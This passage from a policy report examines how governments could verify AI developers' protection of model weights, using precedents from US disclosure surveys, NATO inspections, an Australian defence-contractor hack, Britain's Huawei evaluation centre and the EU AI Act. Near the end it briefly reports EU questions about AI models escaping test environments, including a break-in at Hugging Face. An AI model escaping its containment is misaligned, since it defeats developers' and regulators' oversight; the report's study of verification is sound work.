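The United States does some checking of its own through security surveys. The National Disclosure Policy Committee, made up of officials from several departments, sends teams to foreign governments and their defence industries. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *National Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)* describes the Pentagon office that runs the committee and leads these surveys.

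The US Department of Defense's *United States National Disclosure Policy* (2001), a Pentagon official's talk to an industry conference in Canberra, explains the reasoning. Negotiating an agreement establishes a partner's intent to protect American secrets, and the survey determines whether the partner can protect them. The surveys are reciprocal, and many foreign governments have carried them out in the United States.

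According to Defense Security Cooperation University, the teams review personnel, information, industrial and physical security. They also ask the local American embassy for its views. Visitors can read the vetting rules, look at strongrooms and registers, and ask the host's inspectors how they check a company. They can't repeat thousands of background checks or visit every contractor, so for these they rely on the host's assurances and whatever the embassy and American intelligence know.

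A survey can therefore support the control claim at the sites the team visits. For the coverage claim, the visitors can use the host's registers and the host's inspections of contractors. This is more evidence than a product certificate offers, but it still depends on the host. The surveys provide little support for the resistance claim. Nothing in the agreement with Japan lets visitors try to break in, so they could approve a network that a skilled attacker would get through quickly.

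### What follows from a finding

The committee uses the surveys to set the highest classification of military information that each country may receive in each of eight categories, such as training, weapons in service and production methods. In an invented example from the 2001 US Department of Defense paper, "Country A" may receive secret information about weapons but only confidential information about how to produce them. Officials made about 12,000 disclosure decisions a year at the time, so a change to one country's limits could affect many of them.

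This gives the United States a graded response to a disappointing survey. It can lower a limit, hold back one kind of information or ask for improvements before sending more. The host wants the information, so it has a reason to fix the problem. The same approach could work for AI. A government might let a partner's data centre hold the weights of last year's model but withhold the newest model's until the centre improves its controls.

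Outsiders learn almost nothing about the results of these visits. The list of country limits is classified. The American rule for contractors, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does not name the countries with agreements, because some asked for confidentiality. Secrecy probably makes hosts more candid. But a third government that wanted to know whether Japan's contractors were secure would have to send its own team or ask Washington to share its findings.

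It is also hard to tell how thorough the surveys are. In 2001 the committee had no staff or travel budget of its own for them and relied on its member agencies for both. *Defense Trade* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that officials needed better information when deciding on weapons transfers. Visiting all 72 partners once every five years would take about 14 surveys a year.

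### NATO's inspectors

NATO has common rules and a standing group of inspectors. Its *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) binds every member state and covers how governments place classified contracts with companies. National authorities clear the companies and their staff. The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's headquarters, periodically inspects how each member's system protects NATO information. It raises any needed corrections with the national authority and informs the alliance's leadership about the state of security, but it does not publish its inspection reports.

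A joint office gives a small member evidence about all the others without its having to send a team to each. Inspectors who visit many countries can also compare them better than a bilateral team that examines only one partner. A group of allies could set up a similar office for AI and share the few specialists who understand how developers store weights.

A joint office would have the same limits as the national systems it inspects. NATO inspectors examine how well NATO's own information is protected, so they have no reason to look at a member's other secrets or at a company that holds no NATO information.

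### The theft from an Australian subcontractor

In July 2016 an attacker broke into the network of an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, a subcontractor on Australian defence projects. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security agency, didn't learn of the breach until November, according to Space War's *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack*. Defence Connect's *F-35 and naval vessels information stolen in cyber hack* reported that a partner organisation had warned ASD. The attacker was still active in the network at the time. The public heard about the theft in October 2017.

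The attacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, including technical information on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport aircraft, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. An ASD official recalled in Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* that one document was a diagram of a new ship, so detailed that a viewer could zoom in on the captain's chair.

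The firm's defences would have failed a basic inspection. Technology Decisions' *'Alf' stole 30 GB of sensitive military data* reports that one employee managed all the firm's computers and that the firm used default logins. The attacker exploited software that had gone 12 months without an update, but could also have entered the web portal with the username "admin" and the password "admin", the National Law Review reported. All the servers shared one administrator password, so anyone who had it could move between them (IBTimes UK's *A hacker stole secrets about fighter jets, bomb kits and more* traces the route to the firm's emails). iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* quotes the ASD official as saying that the attacker had "full, unfettered access".

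The data were not classified, although some news reports called them secret or even top secret. SBS's *Identity unknown for hacker who stole sensitive defence data* reports that the defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, insisted they were only commercially sensitive. He also said he didn't know who had taken them. American arms-export rules restricted who could receive the data, but that did not make them classified.

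The allied arrangement therefore had little chance of catching the problem. Australia and the United States signed a security agreement in 2002, but its clearances, registers and visits apply only to classified information. Officials told an Australian parliamentary committee that the agreement had no formal monitoring regime, only regular contact between the two countries' security agencies, which might include visits. Australia itself would monitor Australian companies that handled American classified information.

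The theft is therefore weak evidence about how well allies protect classified data. If the firm had needed a facility clearance for these files, an Australian inspector might well have noticed the default passwords. The theft shows more clearly that a foreign government can be satisfied with its partner's system even though a small company holds valuable designs on servers that the system never required anyone to inspect.

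### Whose secrets the visitors check

Under these agreements, the visiting state checks how the host protects secrets that the visitor supplied. The United States, for example, inspects how Japan handles American information, and can stop supplying more if it is dissatisfied. A Japanese government worried about theft from a Californian AI developer would be asking to inspect how the United States protects American model weights. Japan supplies nothing that it could withhold in response to poor security, and the United States has no obligation to allow the inspection.

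This inspection arrangement fits much better when a developer places its model weights abroad. If an American company ran its latest model in a data centre near Osaka, the American government, as the verifying state, could ask Japan, as the host, to clear the site, vet the staff and accept visits, much as it does when it shares a missile design. It could also have the weights removed if a visit found poor security. Allies may do best to begin with such cases, since the verifying state has an obvious interest in inspection and the host gains access to a model it wants.

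A government that only uses the model could try to negotiate inspection rights by making them a condition for hosting a data centre or buying the developer's services for its ministries. It would still be asking for more than any existing agreement provides.

### Whether weights would have to be classified

Most model weights, like the stolen Australian files, are valuable and sensitive but unclassified. The agreement with Japan covers defence-related information held by government authorities or generated by or for them. It would not cover weights that a company trained with private money for its own customers, unless a government body obtained a copy for defence use.

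The American government can't simply classify an AI developer's model weights. The president's order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. To classify the weights, the government would have to take some control of them, or Congress would have to pass a law like the one for nuclear weapons design, which treats certain information as secret from the moment someone creates it.

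Classifying the weights would bring them under clearances, registers and the existing network of agreements. It would also heavily burden a company that serves a model to millions of people, because every machine that runs the model needs the weights in usable form. Presumably each of those machines would have to be in a secure building and each administrator would need a clearance. The company might reasonably decide to offer the model in fewer places.

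Two allies could instead write an agreement for unclassified weights. They would replace the definition of classified information with a list of models and keep most of the other provisions, including inspections of contractors, reports of suspected losses and reciprocal visits. The agreement could at first cover one model or one data centre. The United States already writes security agreements for individual arms sales, and DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages those sales, provides the wording in its *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*.

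### Staff of many nationalities

Leading AI developers recruit researchers from all over the world, but the United States normally grants full clearances only to its own citizens. Non-citizens can get at most a limited authorisation, and only in rare cases.

Under the NATO procedure described in DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a French engineer at a cleared American company may see NATO secrets for one specific contract if France supplies a certificate, which American officials verify directly with the French government. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for citizens of participating states. It would not help with an engineer from China or Iran, because the United States would be very unlikely to accept an assurance from either government. Someone else would have to vet that engineer, with little access to records from the country where he grew up.

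Posting staff abroad would be even harder. In 2020, DCSA prohibited American contractors from assigning foreign employees outside the United States to programmes involving access to classified information. If the weights were classified, a developer under that rule couldn't send a French engineer to help run a data centre near Osaka.

Developers could reduce the problem by giving fewer people direct access to the weights. Most researchers can test a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. The agreement could then require full vetting only for administrators, approvers and others who could export the weights, perhaps a few dozen people. A visitor would have to check that the interface prevented copying, because any researcher who could get around it would also need full vetting.

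### How far a visit reaches down the supply chain

The agreement with Japan covers classified information wherever the government, its contractors or their subcontractors store or access it. For AI, the same rule would cover a cloud company that runs the model on its servers and any specialist that keeps a backup. The host state would have to clear and inspect each site, and the visitors could ask to see a few of them.

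A firm that maintains the servers would be a less clear case. Its technicians may never open a file, but they might be able to connect to a machine that holds the weights. The parties would need to say whether being able to reach the weights counts as access. If they left it out, a company with one overworked administrator could again become the easiest route for an attacker to reach the weights.

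The makers of chips, network equipment and firmware would mostly fall outside the agreement because they never hold the weights. Yet a malicious change to their products could give a thief access to the weights. Many of the factories are in a third country that hasn't signed the agreement. Inspection visits would have to be combined with checks on the equipment itself.

### Long practice and legal protection

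Allies have used this model for decades and accept the intrusion, which is the best argument for it. Australia and the United States made their first arrangements for exchanging classified information in 1950 and replaced them with a binding treaty in 2002 at America's request. Officials on both sides have procedures for requesting a visit and reporting a loss. Diplomats who wanted inspections of AI developers could start from tested wording.

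These agreements also protect what visitors learn. If the host marks its description of a developer's defences as classified and supplies it under the agreement, the visiting state needs written permission to pass it to a third country or use it for another purpose. The agreement with Japan also requires each side to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets. A developer would have good reason to want such rules before showing foreign officials where it keeps its cryptographic keys.

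This protection depends on good faith, however. Under the Australian agreement, the two governments settle disputes by consultation and may not take them to a court or any third party. An intelligence service that used an inspector's notes to plan a theft would be breaking the agreement, but the host might never find out. Allies may accept that risk because a government caught cheating would have much else to lose. Rivals would probably need managed access, with rules that let the developer shield its secrets from the inspectors.

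Governments can also end these agreements. The agreement with Japan renews automatically each year unless one side gives 90 days' notice. Under the Australian agreement, the duty to protect information already exchanged continues after termination. An AI agreement would need the same clause, because a description of a developer's defences could remain useful to a thief long after the last visit.

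## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

In 2010 Britain began to examine Huawei's products far more closely than allies examine each other's contractors. Huawei, a Chinese company, was one of the world's largest suppliers of telecoms equipment, and British operators were installing its products in networks the whole country depends on. Engineers with British security clearances read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers write, to look for weaknesses.

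Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The government wanted "reasonable assurance", in the words of the HCSEC Oversight Board, that the company's growing role posed no threat to national security.

### Who paid and who decided

The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for it, but it answered to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The trade blog Commsrisk called this arrangement unusual. In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee raised concerns about the centre and asked for an urgent review of its effectiveness. That December, Prime Minister Cameron told Parliament that officials had completed the review (Cameron 2013, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*).

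The government then created the oversight board, which first met in 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from government departments and telecoms operators. Its terms of reference, reprinted in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), require it to work by consensus but give GCHQ the final decision if members disagree. GCHQ also takes the lead in appointing the centre's senior managers.

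All permanent staff need Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits work under escort until they get it, which typically takes six months. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave.

Huawei paid for the centre, which created the same conflict of interest as when a company pays its own auditor. As a safeguard, the British government paid Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. The auditors found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three evaluation reports, all on low-impact issues, before the NCSC or the operators did. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the HCSEC Oversight Board complained of a more serious problem in 2020, when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

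### What the engineers examined

At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. That year it completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of "solutions", meaning several Huawei products connected as a particular operator uses them. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it met that target.

Huawei also checked the centre's security. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams assessed the site, and a team from Huawei's headquarters separately accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Huawei was in effect judging whether a site in another country could keep its secrets. A verifying state wants to know something similar about model weights, so this accreditation is a closer precedent than the engineers' work on Huawei's products.

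When the engineers found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected themselves. They did this in 2019.

NCSC officials also met Huawei in Shanghai in June 2018, where the company presented its process for managing software from outside suppliers and some evidence that its staff followed it. The officials then chose one component, a widely used encryption library called OpenSSL, and had specific queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results gave a much worse impression than the presentation had, showing that Huawei's products were allowed to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some of them unsupported and with known flaws.

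### Matching reviewed code to running code

Before a phone mast's electronics can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that is much harder for people to read. The engineers in Banbury therefore had to show that the source code they had reviewed was what Huawei had used to build the binaries in British networks. Otherwise Huawei could have shown them one program and shipped another, by accident or on purpose.

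To establish a match, the engineers need Huawei to hand over the complete source code and the build environment, which includes the compiler, its settings and the scripts that assemble the product. They build the product themselves and compare the result with the version that Huawei released in China. The board calls a successful comparison "binary equivalence". The two files can differ, but someone must be able to explain every difference. The engineers then need to confirm that British operators have installed the version that Huawei released.

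The engineers first tried this in 2011 and found it impossible, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to deliver all of the code and had done so by December 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones, so the engineers had been reviewing incomplete programs for most of the centre's first seven years.

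Even complete source code was not enough to verify the equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a build process in which machines still held files from earlier builds and many tools were long out of support. Some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code, depending on how the machine was set up. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a pilot and got one, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

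A year later the engineers had matched eight product builds, which gave the board confidence that they had inspected those specific products. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes each match as "a bespoke project". Huawei's ordinary build process still did not produce matches, so the NCSC doubted that the matches would continue. Huawei promised to provide a match for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

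Huawei also added to the work by supplying different software to different customers. In 2019 the engineers had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei claimed that all five came from a global product line, but the board saw no evidence of this and so couldn't rely on tests of the same product in other countries.

Even a perfect match shows only that two programs are the same. The board pointed out that a match gives no assurance that the program is well written or secure.

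### Seventy copies of one library

In 2018 the centre's engineers read and compared the code of two releases of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The earlier release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL in four versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. Each time someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have to find and repair every affected copy, including files that its own programmers had modified.

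The later release was tidier, with six complete copies of OpenSSL in two versions and 17 partial copies from three versions. It still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The engineers also counted how often the software used unsafe functions for copying data. These functions copy data into memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Huawei's own rules required safe versions, which check the size. On a circuit board that handles traffic from the public network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of copying functions were to unsafe versions. For functions that copy text, the figure was 22 per cent.

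In some places Huawei's programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that discarded the size limit and called the unsafe version. A reviewer who searched the source code for unsafe functions could easily miss it. The board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. These included default passwords and errors that would let an attacker crash the equipment. The NCSC believed that the defects resulted from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, but many kinds of attacker could exploit them.

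### "Limited assurance"

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government that any risks from Huawei's involvement "have been sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this, because of the failure to match code to binaries and because some software from outside suppliers would lose support before Huawei retired the products containing it.

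The 2019 and 2020 reports kept the phrase and applied it to the long term. The board added that the risks of future Huawei products would be difficult to manage until the company repaired its underlying engineering processes. Even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had produced a fairly good understanding of the defects in existing equipment. In an emergency, the NCSC could use that knowledge to tell Huawei exactly what to repair.

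Huawei had received many of these criticisms before. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on the faults in Huawei's build process, and the company rejected the findings. Two years later it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform how it developed software. The board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

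To get something more concrete, the board asked for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station. Huawei delivered a document in October 2018 that mostly described the product's functions and the company's intended processes. The NCSC and the operators found it unacceptable and gave Huawei another four weeks, but the company made no substantive progress.

In 2019 the engineers found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei fixed them on time, but in the process its programmers added a command that switched off other layers of protection. The product had already gone through the transformation programme. The board reported in 2020 that the NCSC had seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the $2 billion.

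Huawei did better at fixing individual problems once the NCSC had identified them. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards that ran an old operating system by the end of 2019, and another 35 per cent in 2020. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year. But new evaluations kept finding similar faults, and the oversight board concluded that there had been "no overall improvement" in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected.

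### The change of policy in 2020

The limited assurance did not by itself lead Britain to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, after two critical reports, the government set conditions for using suppliers that posed a heightened risk. One condition for using Huawei was that the centre continue its work.

American sanctions made the centre's work harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, and with it the centre, whose engineers then had trouble obtaining some of their testing tools. Huawei also began replacing American components with parts from other suppliers, so the engineers would have to examine much more hardware to be as confident as before.

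In May 2020 the US government tightened its rules on products made abroad with American technology. On 14 July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC also advised them to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it was concerned that neither it nor the centre could still provide sufficient assurance about them. The centre's engineers had spent years learning the weaknesses of one generation of equipment, and much of that knowledge would not apply to the next.

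The centre stayed open after the decision, and in November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which is not on the Entity List but still belongs indirectly to Huawei. Companies House's official register entry from 2024, *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, lists the company as active in Banbury, as does CorpSignals' 2026 profile of the same name, which is compiled from register data. These records show that the company exists, but not how much evaluation it still does. In 2021 the government still required the centre's work wherever Huawei equipment remained in public networks, so some evaluation has presumably continued.

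The public has learned much less about that work since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve publication of the board's next report.

### A success in detection

The NCSC saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the arrangement was working. There is a good case for this view, since a team of about 40 people found faults across the products of one of the world's largest equipment makers and traced many of them to how the company built its software. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) describes that year's report as the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government.

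The NCSC was partly judging its own work, but the board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, agreed its reports unanimously. This is unusual support for the findings, because Huawei had little reason to endorse false claims that its programmers ignored their own rules.

Detection was slow, however. The reassuring advice of 2016 came when the engineers had only part of the source code and couldn't match it to the equipment. The board based its conclusion about the networks on evidence about the code in Banbury. Repairs took even longer, and the NCSC never became confident that Huawei would write better software without being told what to fix.

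### What an inspector of AI developers could use

Deep access made it much easier to prove poor practice than good. A single default password is enough to show that a company has broken its own rules, but one well-written product is little evidence that the next will be as good. The board therefore wanted sustained improvement over several versions and products before it would raise its level of assurance. Inspectors at an AI developer could likewise report a failure the same day if they found an unguarded copy of its model weights, but finding none would give them evidence only for the control claim.

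An inspector would also have to check that the developer uses what it shows. If a developer handed over the source code for its two-person approval software, the inspector would need to build it, compare the result with the program on the storage servers, and repeat the comparison at every site and after every update. Huawei's special builds for Britain suggest that a developer should make repeatable builds part of its normal process before any inspector arrives. Signed measurements of the running software could then help show that the servers had loaded the right version.

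Queries like those in Shanghai would be easy to run at an AI developer. Inspectors could choose one model and watch engineers use the live systems to list every stored copy of its weights. The list wouldn't prove the coverage claim, but it would be better evidence than an inventory prepared in advance.

The centre's findings about Huawei's products are weak evidence of whether Huawei could resist theft, because a company can write careless software and guard its secrets well, or the reverse. The centre's engineers looked for ways to attack a British phone network. They had no mandate to check who in Shenzhen could copy the source code, how Huawei vetted those people or whether intruders were already in its office computers. To assess how well a developer resists theft, a verifying state would need access to the developer's systems and staff, which is considerably more intrusive than reading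 the code of a product for sale.

The developer would also find it harder to trust the inspectors. GCHQ, an intelligence agency, received the list of flaws in Huawei's equipment, but Britain had a strong interest in getting them repaired because the equipment was in its own networks. If the agency found flaws in a foreign developer's weight storage, it might prefer to exploit them. An ally might accept a promise to disclose every flaw to the developer at once, without the exception that Britain kept for serious cases, but a rival probably wouldn't.

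Huawei wanted to sell to British operators, so it accepted the centre, paid for the staff and handed over its code. An AI developer might accept similar demands to sell in a large enough market, if the government there had the legal power to make them.

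## The European Union's powers over foreign AI developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use its AI Office to question these companies, examine their models and fine them.

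The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers must adequately protect these models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. This duty lets the Commission ask a company in California how it protects its model weights.

### From a question to a fine

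The Commission can start by requesting documents or information under Article 91 of the Act. It may hold an informal dialogue with the company before sending the request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model to see whether the company complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists both grounds. The Commission may appoint independent experts and can demand access to the model's programming interface or source code.

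The European Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow the Commission to ask for access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission has to specify what it wants, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can then require the company to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

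### What the Code of Practice makes checkable

A company could claim that almost any measures were "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing does not prove compliance either, because EU law gives the Code no presumption of conformity.

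A signatory must write a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, plus any others the company expects. This minimum is close to the range of attackers covered by SL3. A company that wrote its goal narrowly could leave out foreign intelligence services, which a verifying state may worry about most.

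The Code then lists measures to prevent unauthorised access and theft. ASIS, an association of security professionals, mentions multi-factor login and restrictions on sharing devices and accounts among these measures. The most useful item for verification is a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, because an inspector could use it to start checking the coverage claim. The Code also calls for outside security reviews and staged attacks, but gives the company much discretion in deciding when it needs them.

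The company gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework describing its approach, and a separate report on each model. The framework must set out who in the company owns, oversees, monitors and gives assurance about each risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). If someone steals a model's weights, the company has to tell the AI Office within five days of finding out.

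An evaluator can test specific statements in these documents. For example, if a company writes that only a dozen people can export the weights, the evaluator can ask for their names and compare them with the accounts on the storage system.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press was reporting on the requests by 26 August.

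The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that they included developers of some of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. A spokesman told the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026). Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. But Euractiv and Mondaq connect the figure of 30 to a separate set of questions about copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security.

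Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It asked about cybersecurity and the protection of buildings and equipment. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with security advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

It is not obvious whether the requests were legally binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a company's own model, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it must not lie if it does answer. Article 91, which covers requests about the models themselves, does not treat simple requests separately, and Mondaq describes requests under it as legally binding. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send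 a second request if the first went unanswered, and a company that ignored the second would risk a fine. The companies answered, so nobody has tested whether they had to.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, this time about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their security practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced an evaluation or a fine.

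### What a written answer can establish

The Commission can hold a company to its written answers. Suppose it asks for every location that stores a model's weights, and the company lists six. If a seventh turns up later, the Commission can fine the company for an incomplete answer without proving that its security was poor. It has five years to do so, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

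The threat of a fine deters a company only if it expects to be found out. With a maximum fine of €600 million and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine for hiding a bad practice is at most €30 million. Proper controls for the weights of a leading model could easily cost more. The AI Office can raise the chance of discovery by comparing answers from several companies. It has also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, which may help more, because an engineer who knows what the company is hiding can tell the AI Office.

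Fines can't make a company report something it doesn't know about. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing. A company that has overlooked a copy of its weights would leave it off the list in good faith.

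A letter is therefore some evidence for the control claim and a starting point for the coverage claim. It is very little evidence for the resistance claim, which even an accurate list of controls can't establish. A company's account may also make its systems look better than they are, as British officials found with Huawei in Shanghai.

### Examining a developer from Brussels

An evaluation could produce better evidence. The Commission could demand an account with storage administrator rights at a developer in San Francisco. An expert in Brussels could use it to check whether copying a file requires two people's approval, by trying to copy a harmless file with only one. The expert could also search for copies missing from the company's register. These checks would test the company's claims about its controls directly, but only on the systems that the account could reach.

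The Commission has a decent argument that it can evaluate a company's storage as well as its model, though the developer might object. An evaluation can assess whether a developer meets its obligations, and protecting the model is one of them. The procedural rules also mention hosting infrastructure. But most evaluations will probably focus on what models can do, and the Commission has not yet shown that it interprets the rules to cover storage.

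A remote expert would still miss a copy on a disconnected server or with a business partner, and couldn't check the locks on the building. Someone would have to inspect these in person, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power to do that outside the EU. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no right to enter premises anywhere.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office a right of on-site inspection in July 2026. This right covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Officials may enter the company's premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. But the premises must be in the EU, so officials could search an office in Dublin and not the headquarters in San Francisco. If the company rents its European servers from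 a cloud provider, the data centre may not count as the company's premises. To visit an American site, the Commission would need the company's invitation and probably the American government's consent.

The AI Office would also need enough people. It has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Britain's centre for Huawei equipment employed about as many people as the unit does, but to examine one company's products. The Commission can hire outside experts, but few people know how to test whether model weights are stored securely, and many of them probably work for the developers.

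### How the Commission protects what it learns

A full set of answers would show a thief which defences each leading developer has and lacks. The AI Act requires officials to keep business secrets confidential and to protect the information against cyberattack. Outside experts must meet the same requirements, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months.

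If the Commission moves towards a fine, the accused company has a right to see the evidence, which may include documents from its competitors. The company's own staff get redacted versions. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full text, and they may not pass it on. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar rules that the Commission has proposed for cases about AI systems.

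These rules are designed to keep secrets from competitors. They do not specify what class of attacker the Commission's computers, or an expert's, should withstand. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to know how several developers protect their weights might find it easier to break into the one office that holds all their answers than into each developer.

When the Commission evaluates a model, it may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see what they are testing and prepare for it. But RAND expects access logs even at SL1. An intruder who took over an evaluator's account while logging was off could copy files without leaving a record. It would be safer to keep the log and have a third party hold it until the evaluation is over.

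### Companies that leave, and models that never arrive

The Commission's leverage depends on a company wanting European customers. If a company withdraws a model from the EU, the Commission can still fine it for what it did before, but may struggle to collect if the company has no assets in Europe. The Commission would also lose its grounds for asking about security after the withdrawal, even though Europeans would still be exposed to the consequences if the model were stolen.

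The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before placing them on the market. A developer's newest and most valuable model could therefore be outside the Commission's reach for months, even though thieves would already have reason to steal it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission would gain its powers over an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong. Some lawyers dispute that the rules would apply even then.

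A developer's home government could also obstruct verification. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, protested that Europe was a trusted partner. A government that can stop a company from offering a model could probably also stop it from telling foreigners how it protects the weights. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models under export control in January 2025. Its successor abandoned the rule, but a new one could require a developer to get a licence before giving the Commission access to weights.

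China's Data Security Law of 2021 might already apply. It forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Whether the AI Office is such a body is debatable, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to decide this without asking the Chinese government.

If the Commission and a company's home government gave it conflicting orders, the company would have to break one government's law or leave that government's market, and would most likely obey its home government. The Commission could punish the company but would still not have the information.

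### Lever or overreach

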